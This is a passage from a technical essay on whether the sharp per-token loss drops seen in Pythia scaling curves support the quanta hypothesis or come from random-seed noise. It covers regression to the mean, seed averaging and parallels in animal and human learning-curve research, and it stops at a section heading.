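The formula is smooth, but it produces a plateau and then a fairly narrow rise. If the starting strength $r_0$ is 0.001, the strength goes from 10% to 90% while the training time increases by a factor of 1.9. For ordinary exponential decay, that factor is 22. Lowering $r_0$ to 0.0001 delays the midpoint by a third. Two seeds with different initial weights could therefore learn the same skill equally sharply, but at quite different times.

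### Single tokens in Pythia

The evidence from language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues drew their scaling curves from seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They inspected many curves and printed what they call "extreme examples", some very abrupt and some very smooth. In the interview, Michaud says that tokens whose loss dropped abruptly to about zero seemed to involve facts more often. For tokens with smooth curves, it was less clear that any single piece of knowledge would be enough to predict the token.

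Hand-picked examples can't show how common sharp drops are, and the search covered a very large number of tokens. If chance alone produced a convincing plateau and drop on one token in 100,000, ten million tokens would include about 100 such tokens.

The overall distribution of losses also differs between Pythia and the synthetic task. In the synthetic task, the loss on a subtask is usually either about 1 bit (unsolved) or about 0 (solved), but the losses in Pythia do not form two groups. This is weak evidence against the theory, because pooling tokens with different plateaus would blur the groups even if each token's loss had only two levels.

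To explain both sharp and smooth curves, Michaud and colleagues borrowed two terms from genetics. Cystic fibrosis is a monogenic trait, which means that it depends on a single gene, while polygenic traits depend on many. In the same way, a monogenic token depends on one quantum and a polygenic token on several. If the effects of the quanta add up, the loss on a token is

$$\ell(n) = \ell_\infty + \sum_{j:\,k_j>n} \delta_j$$

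where $k_j$ is the position of a relevant quantum in the learning order and $\delta_j$ is the number of bits it saves. With one quantum the curve has a single step, and with many small contributions spread along the order it looks smooth. Since the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, Michaud and colleagues concluded that most tokens are probably polygenic. The simple derivation of the power law, which treats every token as monogenic, would then describe only a minority of them.

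A polygenic token can also show a sharp drop if its quanta are close together in the order. So even if the theory is right, a sharp drop does not prove that a token depends on a single quantum.

### What would count against the theory

Seven model sizes give six intervals in which the loss on a token can fall. If we place one quantum in each interval and set $\delta_j$ equal to the observed fall, the formula reproduces any falling curve exactly, so no falling curve can contradict the theory. A loss that reliably rose with model size would be a problem for the theory, because new quanta never raise the loss in this formula. But a defender could reply that some quanta help on average and hurt on a few tokens.

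In January 2026 Michaud worried about patching the theory to fit observations, as ancient astronomers did when they added epicycles to their model of the planets. Michaud also admitted that no clean experiment could falsify the theory.

One of the theory's riskier predictions is that the exponent for data should equal $\alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, where $\alpha_N$ is the exponent for model size, so data should always have the smaller exponent. According to the interview, the exponents from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to balance model size and data, lie between this prediction and that of rival theories in which the two are equal. In OpenAI's 2020 study, the exponent for data was larger. On Pythia, an exponent of 0.083 for model size implies about 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06. They judged the results across studies too messy to support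 or contradict the theory.

The theory also predicts that the frequencies of the quanta follow a specific power law. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta using 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly. They grouped tokens whose gradients were similar, meaning that similar changes to the weights would lower the loss on them. Many groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continue a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, give or take at least 0.2, while the theory implied 1.08. On multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1. Because the method was off by about 0.3 there, the rough agreement on language is poor evidence for the theory.

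The method also puts every token in exactly one group, so it assumes that each is monogenic. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the quanta they identify often do not correspond to interpretable skills. It adds that the theory usually treats skills as independent, leaving out how one builds on another.

### Why the drops must not be noise

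Even a perfect match between the exponents would not show that learning is discrete. Suppose that the excess loss on the tokens of quantum $k$ declines as some function $f(p_k t)$ of training time, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. With power-law frequencies, the average excess is then proportional to

$$\sum_k p_k\,f(p_k t) \;\propto\; t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

for large $t$, provided that $f$ eventually falls faster than this average. The shape of $f$ changes only the constant in front. A sudden step and a slow decline therefore produce the same scaling law, so the law is no evidence for either. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) considers a further possibility, that the loss on each token falls as a power law of its own, and breaks the average down into single tokens to decide between the explanations.

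The case for discrete learning in language models therefore depends heavily on the single-token curves, each of which has one run per model size. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the sharp drops could be noise and that several seeds per size would allow a better test. Michaud checked this with extra seeds in 2026. If the drops are noise, the "monogenic" tokens are those on which the losses from the seven runs happened to form a plateau and a drop. Sorting tokens into monogenic and polygenic would then give no information about how many skills each token needs.

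Training curves would still provide some evidence, since the ability to continue repeated sequences appears abruptly within single runs. But one such skill doesn't establish that all learning is discrete. Michaud and colleagues called that assumption probably their riskiest, and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many polygenic tokens.

In 2026, Michaud offered a weak quanta hypothesis as a fallback, in which networks learn only some skills discretely. Smooth loss curves may then reflect gradual learning, so they need not contain hidden steps. But this version no longer explains the scaling law unless the discrete skills account for most of the loss. It is also easier to confirm than to refute. Sharp drops on the same few tokens in seed after seed would be strong evidence for it, but showing that any particular drop was noise would not rule out that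 others are real.

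## How differences between seeds can produce a false drop

Sharp drops on the same tokens in seed after seed would support at least the weak quanta hypothesis, but a curve with one run per model size can't show whether a drop recurs. Each point on it combines the effect of model size with the luck of one run. To separate the two, write the loss on token $i$ at size $N$ with seed $s$ as

$$\ell_i(N,s) = \mu_i(N) + \varepsilon_i(N,s)$$

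where $\mu_i(N)$ is the expected loss, averaged over all possible seeds, and $\varepsilon_i(N,s)$ is how far a particular run lands above or below it. This is a definition, not an assumption about how the losses scatter. The values of $\varepsilon$ average to zero over seeds, but they can form one group or two.

Between two neighbouring sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$, the plotted loss falls by

$$\underbrace{\mu_i(N_1)-\mu_i(N_2)}_{\text{effect of size}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon_i(N_1,s_1)-\varepsilon_i(N_2,s_2)}_{\text{luck}}$$

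The effect of seed differences on the measured drop in loss averages zero over randomly chosen tokens. But selecting tokens with large drops favors those where the smaller model's seed happened to raise the loss and the larger model's seed happened to lower it. Searching more tokens turns up more extreme chance differences.

Random variation in loss at one model size is probably almost independent of the variation at the next, because the initial weights are unrelated. But the original Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so neighbouring sizes may share a little of this variation. Any shared variation cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, which makes false drops rarer.

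### A steady fall that looks like a drop

Suppose a group of tokens has an expected loss of 3 bits at the smallest of three model sizes, 2 bits at the middle size and 1 bit at the largest. Suppose also that each run's loss is equally likely to be exactly one bit above or one bit below the expected loss. With one run per size, eight loss curves are equally likely.

| Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model | Appearance of the curve |
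|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Steady fall |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Steady fall |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Plateau, then a 3-bit drop |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Plateau, then a 3-bit drop |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3-bit drop, then a plateau |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3-bit drop, then a plateau |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Roughly flat |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Roughly flat |

The expected loss on every token falls by 1 bit at each step, but only a quarter of the tokens show this steady fall. Another quarter show a plateau and then a 3-bit drop, and another quarter show the drop one size earlier. Here, a change of 1 bit counts as a plateau when it is next to a change of 3 bits.

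In both curves with a late drop, the middle run was unlucky. That raises the end of the plateau and also the start of the drop, so bad luck at the middle size counts twice. One measure of sharpness is how much the later fall exceeds the earlier one:

$$(\ell_2-\ell_3)-(\ell_1-\ell_2) = 2\ell_2-\ell_1-\ell_3$$

If the seed noise at each size is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, this measure has variance $4\sigma^2+\sigma^2+\sigma^2=6\sigma^2$. Two thirds of that comes from the middle size, which is the run just before the drop. If runs can be repeated at only one size, repeating them there reduces the variance most, but the third from the other two sizes remains.

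### Regression to the mean

Suppose someone picks out the tokens with a late 3-bit drop and retrains all three models with fresh seeds. The expected losses are still 3, 2 and 1 bits, so the late drop now averages 1 bit. The other two bits of the original drop were luck. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of things chosen for an extreme measurement to give a less extreme one the next time. A quarter of the chosen tokens will show the same plateau and drop again, the same share as among all tokens of this kind.

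How much a drop shrinks depends on how noisy the runs are compared with how much the tokens really differ. Suppose the real falls between two sizes are normally distributed over tokens with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the luck in each run is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Among tokens with an observed fall of $D$, the real fall then averages

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+2\sigma^2}\,(D-m)$$

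If real falls average 0.5 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5, and luck also has a standard deviation of 0.5, the fraction is one third. The average real fall behind an observed fall of 3 bits is then about 1.3 bits.

Defenders of discrete learning should object that this formula assumes a single bell-shaped distribution of real drops, with no separate group of tokens whose loss really drops by 5 bits. If such a group exists, a very large observed drop is more likely to be real than the formula implies, because noise seldom produces one. For instance, 1 token in 1,000 might have a real drop that appears in nearly every set of runs, while noise produces a similar drop in 1 in 500 of the others. About a third of the tokens found by a search for such drops would then have real ones.

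We can estimate that proportion by repeating the runs with fresh seeds, because nearly all the real drops recur and most of the false ones don't. One extra set of runs may not be enough, though, because some tokens are much noisier than others. In the worked example, a false drop has a one in four chance of recurring in each fresh set, so it takes five sets to bring the chance of it recurring in all of them down to about 1 in 1,000.

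This works only if the tokens are selected using some runs and tested using others. Including the original run in the average biases the result, because chance variation in that run is the reason the token was selected. With ten seeds per size, including the original run, the average loss on the selected tokens would be about 2.1 bits at the middle size and 0.9 at the largest, a fall of 1.2 bits instead of 1. The bias is small in an average over ten seeds, but adding more tokens doesn't remove it. It is larger in a plot, where the original curve is visible and always shows the drop.

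Selecting tokens by their average loss over several seeds also helps. In the example, a five-seed average shows a 3-bit late drop only if all five runs at the middle size are unlucky and all five at the largest size are lucky. This happens on about 1 token in 1,000, compared with 1 in 4 for a single seed. However, averaging can also flatten a real drop.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, demonstrated regression to the mean on a scale that would be impractical with language models. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds, and repeated this for several lengths of training. In the longest training, which made 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat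 the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on one half was no better than average on the other.

Jordan selected runs and tested them on new images, whereas a search for sharp drops selects tokens, which should be tested on new runs. But Jordan's data are also relevant to single examples. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Assuming that each image has its own probability of being classified correctly, independently of the others, predicted a standard deviation in accuracy between runs of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149.

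If language models behave like this, a run with an ordinary average loss can still be very lucky on a particular token, so discarding runs with poor averages will not remove false drops. But the comparison is limited because the Pythia models went through their training text only about once. After only four passes through the data, some of Jordan's networks were better all round, so his runs varied much more than they would have if the results on each test example were independent (0.56 points against 0.22). These differences in quality may depend on how far a network has converged rather than on the number of passes. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports 10,000 runs per setting of a faster method that needs at most 20 passes, and the variance in underlying quality was again at least five times smaller than the variance in test accuracy.

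### A steady average over unsteady predictions

The standard deviation of the average loss across seeds is often smaller than the 0.0082 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. For a 50-million-parameter model, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports a standard deviation due to the seed of 0.0027, and up to three times that with higher learning rates or smaller batches. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports between 0.0002 and 0.0032 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three separately drawn samples of text. Drawing new samples is a bigger change than reshuffling one sample. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 111-million-parameter model with five seeds in each of many settings for *Straight to Zero* and called the variation "remarkably low". The exception was a high learning rate held constant to the end, which sometimes made the training loss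 spike. All these figures are in nats, and the largest is about 0.012 bits.

Such small numbers put almost no limit on the luck in a single token. If the luck on each token has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the luck on two typical tokens has correlation $\rho$, the average over $n$ tokens has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is one bit, as in the worked example, and $n$ is very large, a standard deviation of 0.004 bits in the average, about what the OpenEuroLLM runs had, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.000016. The loss on single tokens can therefore vary a lot by chance between seeds while the average stays nearly constant.

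Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, had already encountered this when they compared model sizes one example at a time. They used BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words and that researchers fine-tune (train further) for a task. They pretrained five sizes with ten seeds each and fine-tuned every model five times, giving 50 models per size. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, changing the pretraining seed altered 10% to 11% of the predictions at every size, but overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

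With one run per size, the largest model got 4.5% of examples wrong that the next size down got right, and got 7% right that the smaller model got wrong. Most of the 4.5% could be chance rather than ability lost as the model grew, because two copies of the smaller model that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of examples, or roughly 4% in each direction.

Zhong and colleagues estimated how often gaps arise by chance by mixing model sizes. They put five small and five large models in one group and the remaining five of each in another. The groups differ only by chance, so any gap between them on an example is a false discovery. When they compared their smallest size with their largest, the smallest was ahead by at least 40 points on 4.2% of examples, while the mixed groups produced a gap that large on only 0.35%. The difference, about 3.9%, is a lower bound on the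 share of examples where the small model is really better. Between the two largest sizes, the bound was 1.2%. The smaller model was therefore really better on some examples, but getting a bound even that high took ten pretraining seeds per size. The same calculation would work for sharp drops in per-token loss, given repeated runs on both sides of the drop.

They also found that examples on which accuracy improved from the smallest to the medium size tended to improve again from the medium to the largest. Luck alone would produce the opposite pattern, since a lucky medium run makes the first improvement look larger and the second smaller. So on many examples, expected accuracy seems to rise over several sizes rather than jump once between plateaus. But expected accuracy is an average over seeds, and accuracy in each run could still have jumped.

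### How large the luck is in Pythia

PolyPythias has ten seeds per size, which allows similar measurements on the models behind the sharp drops. Van der Wal and colleagues found a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.5 between seeds on multiple-choice questions. With four options and chance agreement of 25%, this means that two seeds pick the same answer on about 62% of questions. Agreement peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at 0.5 around step 10,000.

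Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured differences between seeds and between model sizes on the same scale. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one model to another is the extra loss that the second would have on text drawn from the first, and it is zero only if their predictions are identical. On 10,000 passages from the Pile, Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between seeds at 410M, after excluding the troubled seeds 3 and 4. Between sizes from 410M to 6.9B, the divergence ranged from 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. They conclude that size matters more than the seed, but the divergence between the closest two sizes is only about 1.5 times that between two seeds.

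Their method also permits a rough estimate of $\sigma$, because it infers the divergence from how much the difference between two models' log-probabilities varies from passage to passage. A divergence of 0.1 bits per byte, over passages averaging 972 bytes, implies a standard deviation of about 17 bits per passage. At roughly four bytes per token, a passage has about 240 tokens. If the luck on each token were independent, two seeds would differ by about 1.1 bits on a single token, and each run would lie about 0.75 bits from the expected loss. These single-token figures would be smaller if tokens in the same passage shared some of their luck. They are also root-mean-square figures, so they are consistent with many tokens having almost no luck and a few having several bits of it.

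The number of false drops depends very strongly on how much a token's loss varies between seeds. Suppose the expected loss on a token falls by 0.5 bits from each run to the next, and the choice of seed adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 bits. In three successive runs, the chance that the first two losses are within 1 bit of each other and the third is at least 3 bits below the second is about 1 in 200. Ten million such tokens would produce almost 50,000 false drops. With half as much noise, the chance is about one in a million, and there would be around ten. The relevant noise is the noise on the particular tokens that a search turns up, which an average over all tokens doesn't measure.

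Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, show how uneven it is. They measured the KL divergence between seeds one token at a time, on 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation text, using five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. They found four phases of training:

1. Until about step 16, every model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and the divergence between seeds hardly changes.
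2. From step 16 to step 256, the seeds quickly become more alike. They are learning how common each token is and still largely ignore the context.
3. From step 256 to step 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they begin to use the context, each in its own way.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. This phase begins at about the time when models learn to continue repeated sequences.

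The loss falls throughout, so during the third phase the models' predictions get closer to real text while moving away from each other. In the fourth phase, larger models converge again faster. The smallest barely converge and end about as far apart as they were before training. The measured divergence at 410M may be slightly too high, because the five seeds include seed 3, one of the two whose training loss spiked.

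In the third phase, the seeds stay fairly close to each other on frequent tokens but diverge sharply on infrequent ones, where they finish further apart than they started. They also end up agreeing more on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The divergence varies very little from one context to another in the first two phases, but varies a lot in the last two.

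Seed noise complicates the search for quanta because it should produce most of its false drops on the kinds of tokens where the theory predicts many of the real ones. The tokens on which Michaud saw abrupt drops seemed to involve facts more often, and facts tend to depend on names and other uncommon words, which are the tokens on which seeds disagree most.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that models of that size trained from different seeds agree closely on tokens that a fully trained model predicts with very little loss. A sharp drop ends at a low loss, but this result is only weak evidence that the lower end of the curve is reliable. Most low-loss tokens are easy, and small models predict them too. Tokens that a 410M model gets right after a 160M model has failed are a small and unusual subset, and seeds could agree less on them.

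### Michaud's test with more seeds at 160M

In January 2026, Michaud tested the objection on Pythia. Using the default runs, Michaud selected tokens on which the 70M and 160M models had losses within 1 bit of each other and the 410M model had a loss under 0.5 bits, so the loss looks flat and then drops. Michaud then added the other 160M seeds to the plots and published 2,400 curves.

On many of the tokens, other 160M seeds had made partial progress and had lower losses than the default run. The plateau in the default run was therefore partly due to chance, and the fall to 410M was less abrupt than it first appeared. Seed noise explains a good part of the sharpness in single-run curves, so one such curve is not reliable evidence that a token is monogenic. On some tokens, though, the drop looked discrete in every seed, and it's less clear what can be concluded from those.

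160M was a good choice because it is the size just before the drop, which contributes most of the noise in a curve's sharpness. PolyPythias has nine 160M seeds besides the default. If the noise were as simple as in the worked example, each of these seeds would have an even chance of a loss 2 bits lower than the unlucky default run's, so only 1 in 512 tokens with a false drop would keep its plateau in all nine.

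Nine seeds are less reliable for detecting rare successes. If one 160M seed in ten learns a token, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine will learn it, and if one in five does, the chance is 13%. Even when none of the nine succeeds, the true success probability could be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. A clean plateau in every seed therefore shows that 160M models usually fail to learn the token, but it doesn't rule out that some would learn it.

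The larger gap is at 410M, where there was still only one run. Curves from different 160M models all end at that run's loss, and Michaud chose the tokens because that loss was low. In the worked example, retraining only the middle model leaves an average late drop of 2 bits on the selected tokens, twice the real drop. The result would be even more misleading if each seed either learned a token or didn't, with nothing in between. Suppose that no 160M seed learns a token and one in five 410M seeds does. The token enters the sample only if the default 410M run learned it, and the drop then looks discrete from all ten 160M seeds, even though four in five new 410M runs would show no drop.

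Repeating the 70M run with other seeds also matters, though less. If a 70M run happens to have an unusually low loss, it can hide the improvement between 70M and 160M and create a false plateau. PolyPythias would have allowed both checks, although seeds 3 and 4 at 410M need to be treated separately.

The selection rule still has some merit. A loss under 0.5 bits is a probability above 71%, and small random differences between networks rarely raise a probability from 2% to that level. So on a token with a high plateau, the default 410M model has very probably learned something that the default 160M model hasn't. It is still unclear whether it learned this because of its extra parameters or because of its seed.

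How far the other 160M seeds fell below the plateau also matters. Suppose the default 160M model has a loss of 6 bits on a token and the default 410M model has 0.4. If another 160M seed has a loss of 3 bits, its partial progress counts against the idea that a network either has the relevant knowledge or lacks it. But the seed may have learned one of several quanta that the token needs, for example by narrowing the next word down to a handful of names, or its training may have stopped partway through a drop. If the other seed instead has a loss of 0.4 bits, it has learned the token completely. That rules out a fixed threshold between 160M and 410M, but it fits discrete learning very well, because the seeds fall into two groups. Adding either seed to the plot makes the scaling curve look less abrupt, but the two results support opposite conclusions about how networks learn.

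The logarithm also makes it harder to tell which seeds have made the drop. A fall in loss from 6 bits to 3 is just over half of the fall from 6 to 0.4, but it raises the token's probability only from 1.6% to 12.5%, about a seventh of the way to 76%. The choice of scale can therefore decide whether a seed counts as halfway there or as a failure that has improved slightly, so anyone who sorts the curves by eye needs a rule that stays the same for every token.

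Michaud did not report how many tokens survived, and the strength of his evidence depends on that number. If all 2,400 curves were false drops with noise like that in the worked example, about five would still look discrete in every seed, so a handful of survivors would be little evidence of real transitions. Several hundred would be hard to explain that way, though rare successes at 160M or a lucky 410M run could still account for some of them. Interpreting the count would also require checking how often all the 160M seeds fail together on tokens of similar difficulty that Michaud's rule did not select.

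## How averaging over seeds can hide a real drop

Averaging over several seeds removes most false drops, but it can also smooth out real ones, because one run may learn a token abruptly while others learn it at a different time or not at all.

### Runs that differ in whether they learn

Suppose that, at every model size, a run's final loss on a token is 0.2 bits if it learns the token and 5 bits if it doesn't. If the probability of learning it at four successive sizes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean loss is 4.52, 3.56, 2.12 and 0.68 bits. The mean falls gradually, even though no individual run ends between 0.2 and 5 bits.

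Curves with one run per size look very different. About 71% of them show a single clean drop of 4.8 bits, which can come at any of the three steps between sizes. Another 25% rise at some step, because a larger model failed where a smaller one had succeeded, and the remaining 4% are flat.

### Runs that differ in when they learn

On a training curve, suppose that every run falls from 5 bits to 0 in a single step, at a moment spread evenly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. A quarter of the runs have dropped by step 15,000, so the mean is then 3.75 bits, and at step 20,000 it is 2.5 bits. The mean falls in a straight line, by 0.25 bits every thousand steps. In general,

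$$\bar\ell(t) = \ell_{\text{high}} - (\ell_{\text{high}} - \ell_{\text{low}})\,F(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of runs that have dropped by step $t$. The shape of the mean curve is therefore the shape of the distribution of learning times. If the runs that have not yet dropped are equally likely to do so at every step, the mean decays exponentially, as Harris (2011) notes in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, a study of learning in rats. That is also the curve that the standard theory of gradual conditioning predicts for each animal.

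Real drops take some time. If the drop has the same shape in every run and only its timing differs, the squared widths add up:

$$w_{\text{mean}}^2 = w_{\text{run}}^2 + w_{\text{timing}}^2$$

Here $w_{\text{timing}}$ is the standard deviation of the learning times, and the other two widths measure the spread of the drop over training steps in the same way. Learning times spread evenly over 20,000 steps have a standard deviation of about 5,770 steps. If each run's drop has a width of 1,000 steps instead of zero, the width of the mean curve's drop grows only to about 5,860 steps, a 1.5% difference that is too small to see on a plot.

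The drops in individual runs are thus at most as wide as the drop in the mean curve. A sharp drop in the mean is strong evidence that individual runs drop sharply, because it requires most of them to do so at nearly the same step. A gradual decline in the mean can come from runs that decline gradually or from runs that drop sharply at different steps.

Measurements of grokking give some idea of how much learning times vary between seeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports results for five seeds in each of ten training settings. The standard deviation of the time to generalise was 8% of the mean in the median setting and 18% in the most variable one. If a language model learned some token at step 20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 8%, the loss would drop within a window of about 4,100 steps for the middle 80% of runs. At 18%, the window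 would be about 9,200 steps. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, averaging over seeds would turn a drop between two neighbouring checkpoints into a decline over four to nine of them.

Timing varied most in a setting close to the boundary beyond which networks do not grok. There, chance differences in timing could determine whether a network generalised within the limit of 150,000 steps or failed to.

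Averaging can also change one smooth shape into another. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) shows that the average of many exponential curves tends towards a power function. For instance, if runs decay as $e^{-\lambda t}$ and their rates $\lambda$ follow a gamma distribution with shape $a$ and scale $b$, the mean is exactly $(1+bt)^{-a}$. So a power law in a seed-averaged curve doesn't show that the loss in any single run follows one.

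### Averaged learning curves in psychology

Psychologists have worried about averaged learning curves for almost a century. *Slow or sudden*, a review of the subject, traces the concern to Krechevsky, who argued in the 1930s that only studying individual animals gives valid information about their behaviour. In 1956 William Estes warned that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same mean curve, as Smith and Ell (2015) recount in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*.

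Smith and Ell illustrate the problem with 50 imaginary learners who sort pictures into two categories by a hidden rule. Each learner guesses until the rule suddenly becomes clear, then gets nearly everything right. This happens at block 50 of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. Because the timing varies so much, the group's average accuracy rises slowly throughout, even though each learner improves suddenly.

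In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that averaging across animals had misled research on conditioning. In several kinds of experiment, they found that individual animals began responding more abruptly than theories of gradual learning suggest. Harris then looked for abrupt changes in rats that received a food pellet after a light or a sound. Over 360 trials, he counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray during the signal. An exponential curve fitted the group average almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$).

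Harris also fitted a flexible curve, which could be a sudden step or a slow rise, to the responses of each of 22 rats. Going from 10% to 90% of the final response rate took 129 trials on average, but ranged from 7 to 357. The group average hid large differences between the rats, though most of them did learn gradually. Because averaging can smooth out sudden changes, a smooth mean is not evidence for or against abrupt learning. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, found a similar mixture in people who had to predict an outcome from cues. Some seemed to find the solution at once, some after several trials, and others approached it slowly.

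*Revisiting Hebb* (Musfeld and Oberauer, 2026) describes a method that would suit language models well. In the experiments, people try to recall many lists, one of which is repeated, and average recall of that list improves a little with each repetition. A statistical model separately estimates the share of people who learn the repeated list, the repetition at which each learner starts to improve, and how fast they then improve. Musfeld and Oberauer applied it to about 300 people who memorised arrays of coloured squares and about 300 who memorised strings of consonants. In both groups, learning started late and then went faster than the average curve suggested. The groups differed mainly in how many people learned and when they started, and hardly at all in how fast they learned.

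The same three quantities for a token would be the success probability, the learning time and the width of the drop within a run. The mean loss depends on all three. In honeybee experiments, the success probability mattered a great deal. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* reports that the highest point of the group's learning curve was roughly the share of bees that ever responded, multiplied by how consistently those bees responded. This estimate was off by less than one percentage point on average.

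### Aligning runs on the moment of change

Psychologists also developed a remedy, the backward learning curve, which Smith and Ell credit to Hayes. It aligns the learners' records at the point where each learner reached a set standard, then averages them. With the 50 imaginary learners, this turns the slow rise back into a step. With real people who learned a similar sorting rule, accuracy jumped by 40 percentage points between two successive blocks of six trials. For a token, aligning each seed's training curve at its steepest fall would turn the straight line from 5 bits to 0 back into a vertical drop.

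Alignment can also make a step out of noise. Suppose the loss on a token fluctuates around a constant level in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits between checkpoints. Among 100 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, the largest fall is about 1.8 bits on average. If we align the runs on each run's largest fall and average them, we get a 1.8-bit drop at zero. This artefact is easy to recognise because only the two checkpoints at the drop are out of line, the first too high and the second too low. If the loss is also declining slowly, the levels before and after the drop differ, and the artefact looks much more like a real step.

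When Harris aligned his rats' records on the point of greatest change, using the method of Gallistel and colleagues, the average response rate jumped between one trial and the next. He then simulated 22 rats that learned along smooth exponential curves, with random variation of about the size seen in the real rats. Aligning the simulated records in the same way produced a nearly identical jump.

Smith and Ell found a similar artefact in ALCOVE, a computer model of how people learn categories, which adjusts its weights gradually. The block before the model reaches the standard is by definition below it, so the aligned curve shows a leap. They froze the model's weights at that point and tested it for another 100 blocks to measure its true accuracy. It was already above 90%, so almost all of the leap was an artefact. Their checks indicated that the leap in people was real, because people were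 close to guessing before it, and guessing rarely reaches the standard.

A checkpoint is a frozen network, so its loss on a token contains none of the noise of a short test. But the weights still fluctuate between checkpoints, so the loss does too. As a precaution, one could locate each run's drop using the odd-numbered checkpoints, then average the runs using only the even-numbered ones. This would remove a step caused by independent fluctuations but keep a real one.

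We can also test the plateau before the drop. If learning is all-or-none, with the same chance of learning on each trial, performance should be flat until learning happens. *A fundamental property of all-or-none models* applies this test to children learning concepts, and the results mostly support the all-or-none model, with some departures. However, *A Comparison of Six Statistical Tests for Evaluating Presolution Stationarity* (1988) finds that the usual tests are somewhat biased towards accepting a flat plateau, and recommends tests based on correlation. For a token, such a test would check whether the loss drifts downwards before the drop within each run. A drift would count against a single all-or-none quantum, though other quanta that each help a little could also cause it.

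### Mean, median, mode and the full distribution

Different summaries of the same runs can lead to different explanations of a drop. The values below are for the earlier example, with losses of 5 and 0.2 bits.

| Success probability | Mean (bits) | Median (bits) | Most common loss (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Loss of the mean probability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.52 | 5 | 5 | 1.44 | 3.12 |
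| 0.3 | 3.56 | 5 | 5 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| 0.6 | 2.12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.44 | 0.35 |

The mean makes learning look gradual. The median and the mode make it look as if there is a threshold between the second and third sizes, but only because the success probability passes one half there. Using the median instead of the mean to protect against outliers may therefore lead someone to mistake a change in the share of seeds that succeed for a jump that every seed makes. The mode also depends on how one groups the losses, since ten measured losses are all slightly different.

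Error bars help only a little. Van der Wal and colleagues plot accuracy in PolyPythias as a median with the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the seeds. If two seeds in ten had learned a token, the median and the whole interquartile range would lie at the high loss, and the plot would not show the two successes. Outlier rules can be worse. Van der Wal and colleagues flag a run if its accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size, which is a reasonable way to find broken runs. But if someone applied that rule to the losses on a single token that only one of ten seeds had learned, the successful run would be about 2.8 standard deviations from the mean and would be thrown out.

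With ten seeds, it is easy to plot every run. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) does this for its image classifiers because each run settles on its own stable path, and an average with error bars would make the runs look less stable than they are.

If the plot shows two groups, the natural summary is the probability of success and the mean loss in each group. Zhao and colleagues summarise accuracy this way, counting every run above 20% as a success. This summary distinguishes between more runs learning a token and successful runs predicting it better, both of which lower the mean loss. It also explains why average accuracy on one of their artificial tasks fell over some ranges of model size even though successful runs kept improving, since the larger models in those ranges succeeded less often.

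The cut-off between success and failure is a choice, and varying it tests whether the runs form two separate groups. If they do, any cut-off in the gap between the groups gives the same success probability. If the probability changes as the cut-off moves from 1 bit to 4, many runs fall between those values, and success and failure are the wrong categories.

### Averaging losses or probabilities

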